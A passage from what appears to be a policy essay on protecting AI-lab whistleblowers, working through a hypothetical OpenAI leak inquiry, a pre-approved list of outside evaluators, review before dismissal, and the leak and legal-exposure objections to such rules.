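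If a message containing the design details survives, OpenAI cuts off the leaker's access that day and gives her a written charge. The list does not allow staff to send unreleased designs to other researchers. The reviewer finds that OpenAI would have dismissed anyone who did this, and the leaker loses her job about two weeks later than she would have without the review. OpenAI would have to make a separate case against each of the others.

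If the messages have disappeared, the safeguards may protect her. OpenAI would have only an opened draft, a timer setting on Signal and a denial, so a careful reviewer would probably advise against dismissing her. The company could move her off Astra but would have to keep paying someone who had betrayed it. That outcome is unfair to OpenAI, but any rules that prevented it would also let the company dismiss innocent people on the same evidence.

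### The same dismissals, assuming no leak

Suppose instead that someone else was the source for The Information. Investigators again find that the three knew the design, but no evidence links them to the article, so nobody asks for their phones. The inquiry may never find the source.

OpenAI could still accuse the researchers of other things, and the review would consider each accusation separately. For Korbak, the reviewer would compare what he told METR with METR's contract. For Balesni, the reviewer would check the record of cleared drafts to see whether he sent anything the lab had not approved. For Wang, the reviewer might need only a morning to look for her requests to have the inbox removed, check when she messaged the executive, and find out what happened to other people who opened an email by mistake.

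Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo. They say nobody at OpenAI raised this allegation with them. Under the review, the company would have to include it in the written charge or drop it as a reason for dismissal.

If the researchers' accounts are accurate, all three would probably keep their jobs, perhaps with a warning if a sensitive detail had slipped through. They would still have spent weeks under suspicion, and their colleagues would know it.

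This result depends on the list existing before the trouble started. Without a list, the reviewer would have to ask colleagues what was normal, and they might be too frightened to say they had done the same. An incident also creates needs nobody foresaw, so the lab should add an evaluator to the list on the day it signs the evaluator's contract.

The safeguards would have done nothing for the two employees whose warnings about monitoring came before the breach, because nobody punished them.

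### Delay, leaks and legal exposure

A two-week review delays only punishment. The lab could still cut off someone's access at once, which addresses the objection labs will raise that the review is too slow when secrets are at stake. An employee who expected to be dismissed could raise a concern just to get a review, but she would gain only two weeks' pay unless the reviewer found in her favour.

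The objection about leaks is harder to answer. Transformer acknowledges executives' fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Nothing on the list allows anyone to publish secrets, but every evaluator that holds a lab's information gives spies another target, and an organisation the size of METR cannot protect itself as well as OpenAI can. Cathedral reached Anthropic's systems through other companies' software. A lab can reduce the risk by requiring evaluators to work inside its own systems, where it can limit what they copy. Some risk remains, and the labs accepted it when they promised evaluators access.

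Written charges and reviews help an honest lab, because a lab with nothing in writing will struggle to meet California's burden of proof after it dismisses a whistleblower. Lawyers will object that this creates evidence for a lawsuit, and the records will hurt a lab that dismisses someone for a bad reason. The lab should not try to keep the review secret as legal advice, which Congress suspected HP of doing, because that would also hide the findings from the employee.

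A lab that adopts these rules alone also takes on burdens that its rivals avoid. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, according to Mascellino. At one of those meetings, they could all adopt the list of outside bodies and the review before discipline, so that no lab would have to go first.
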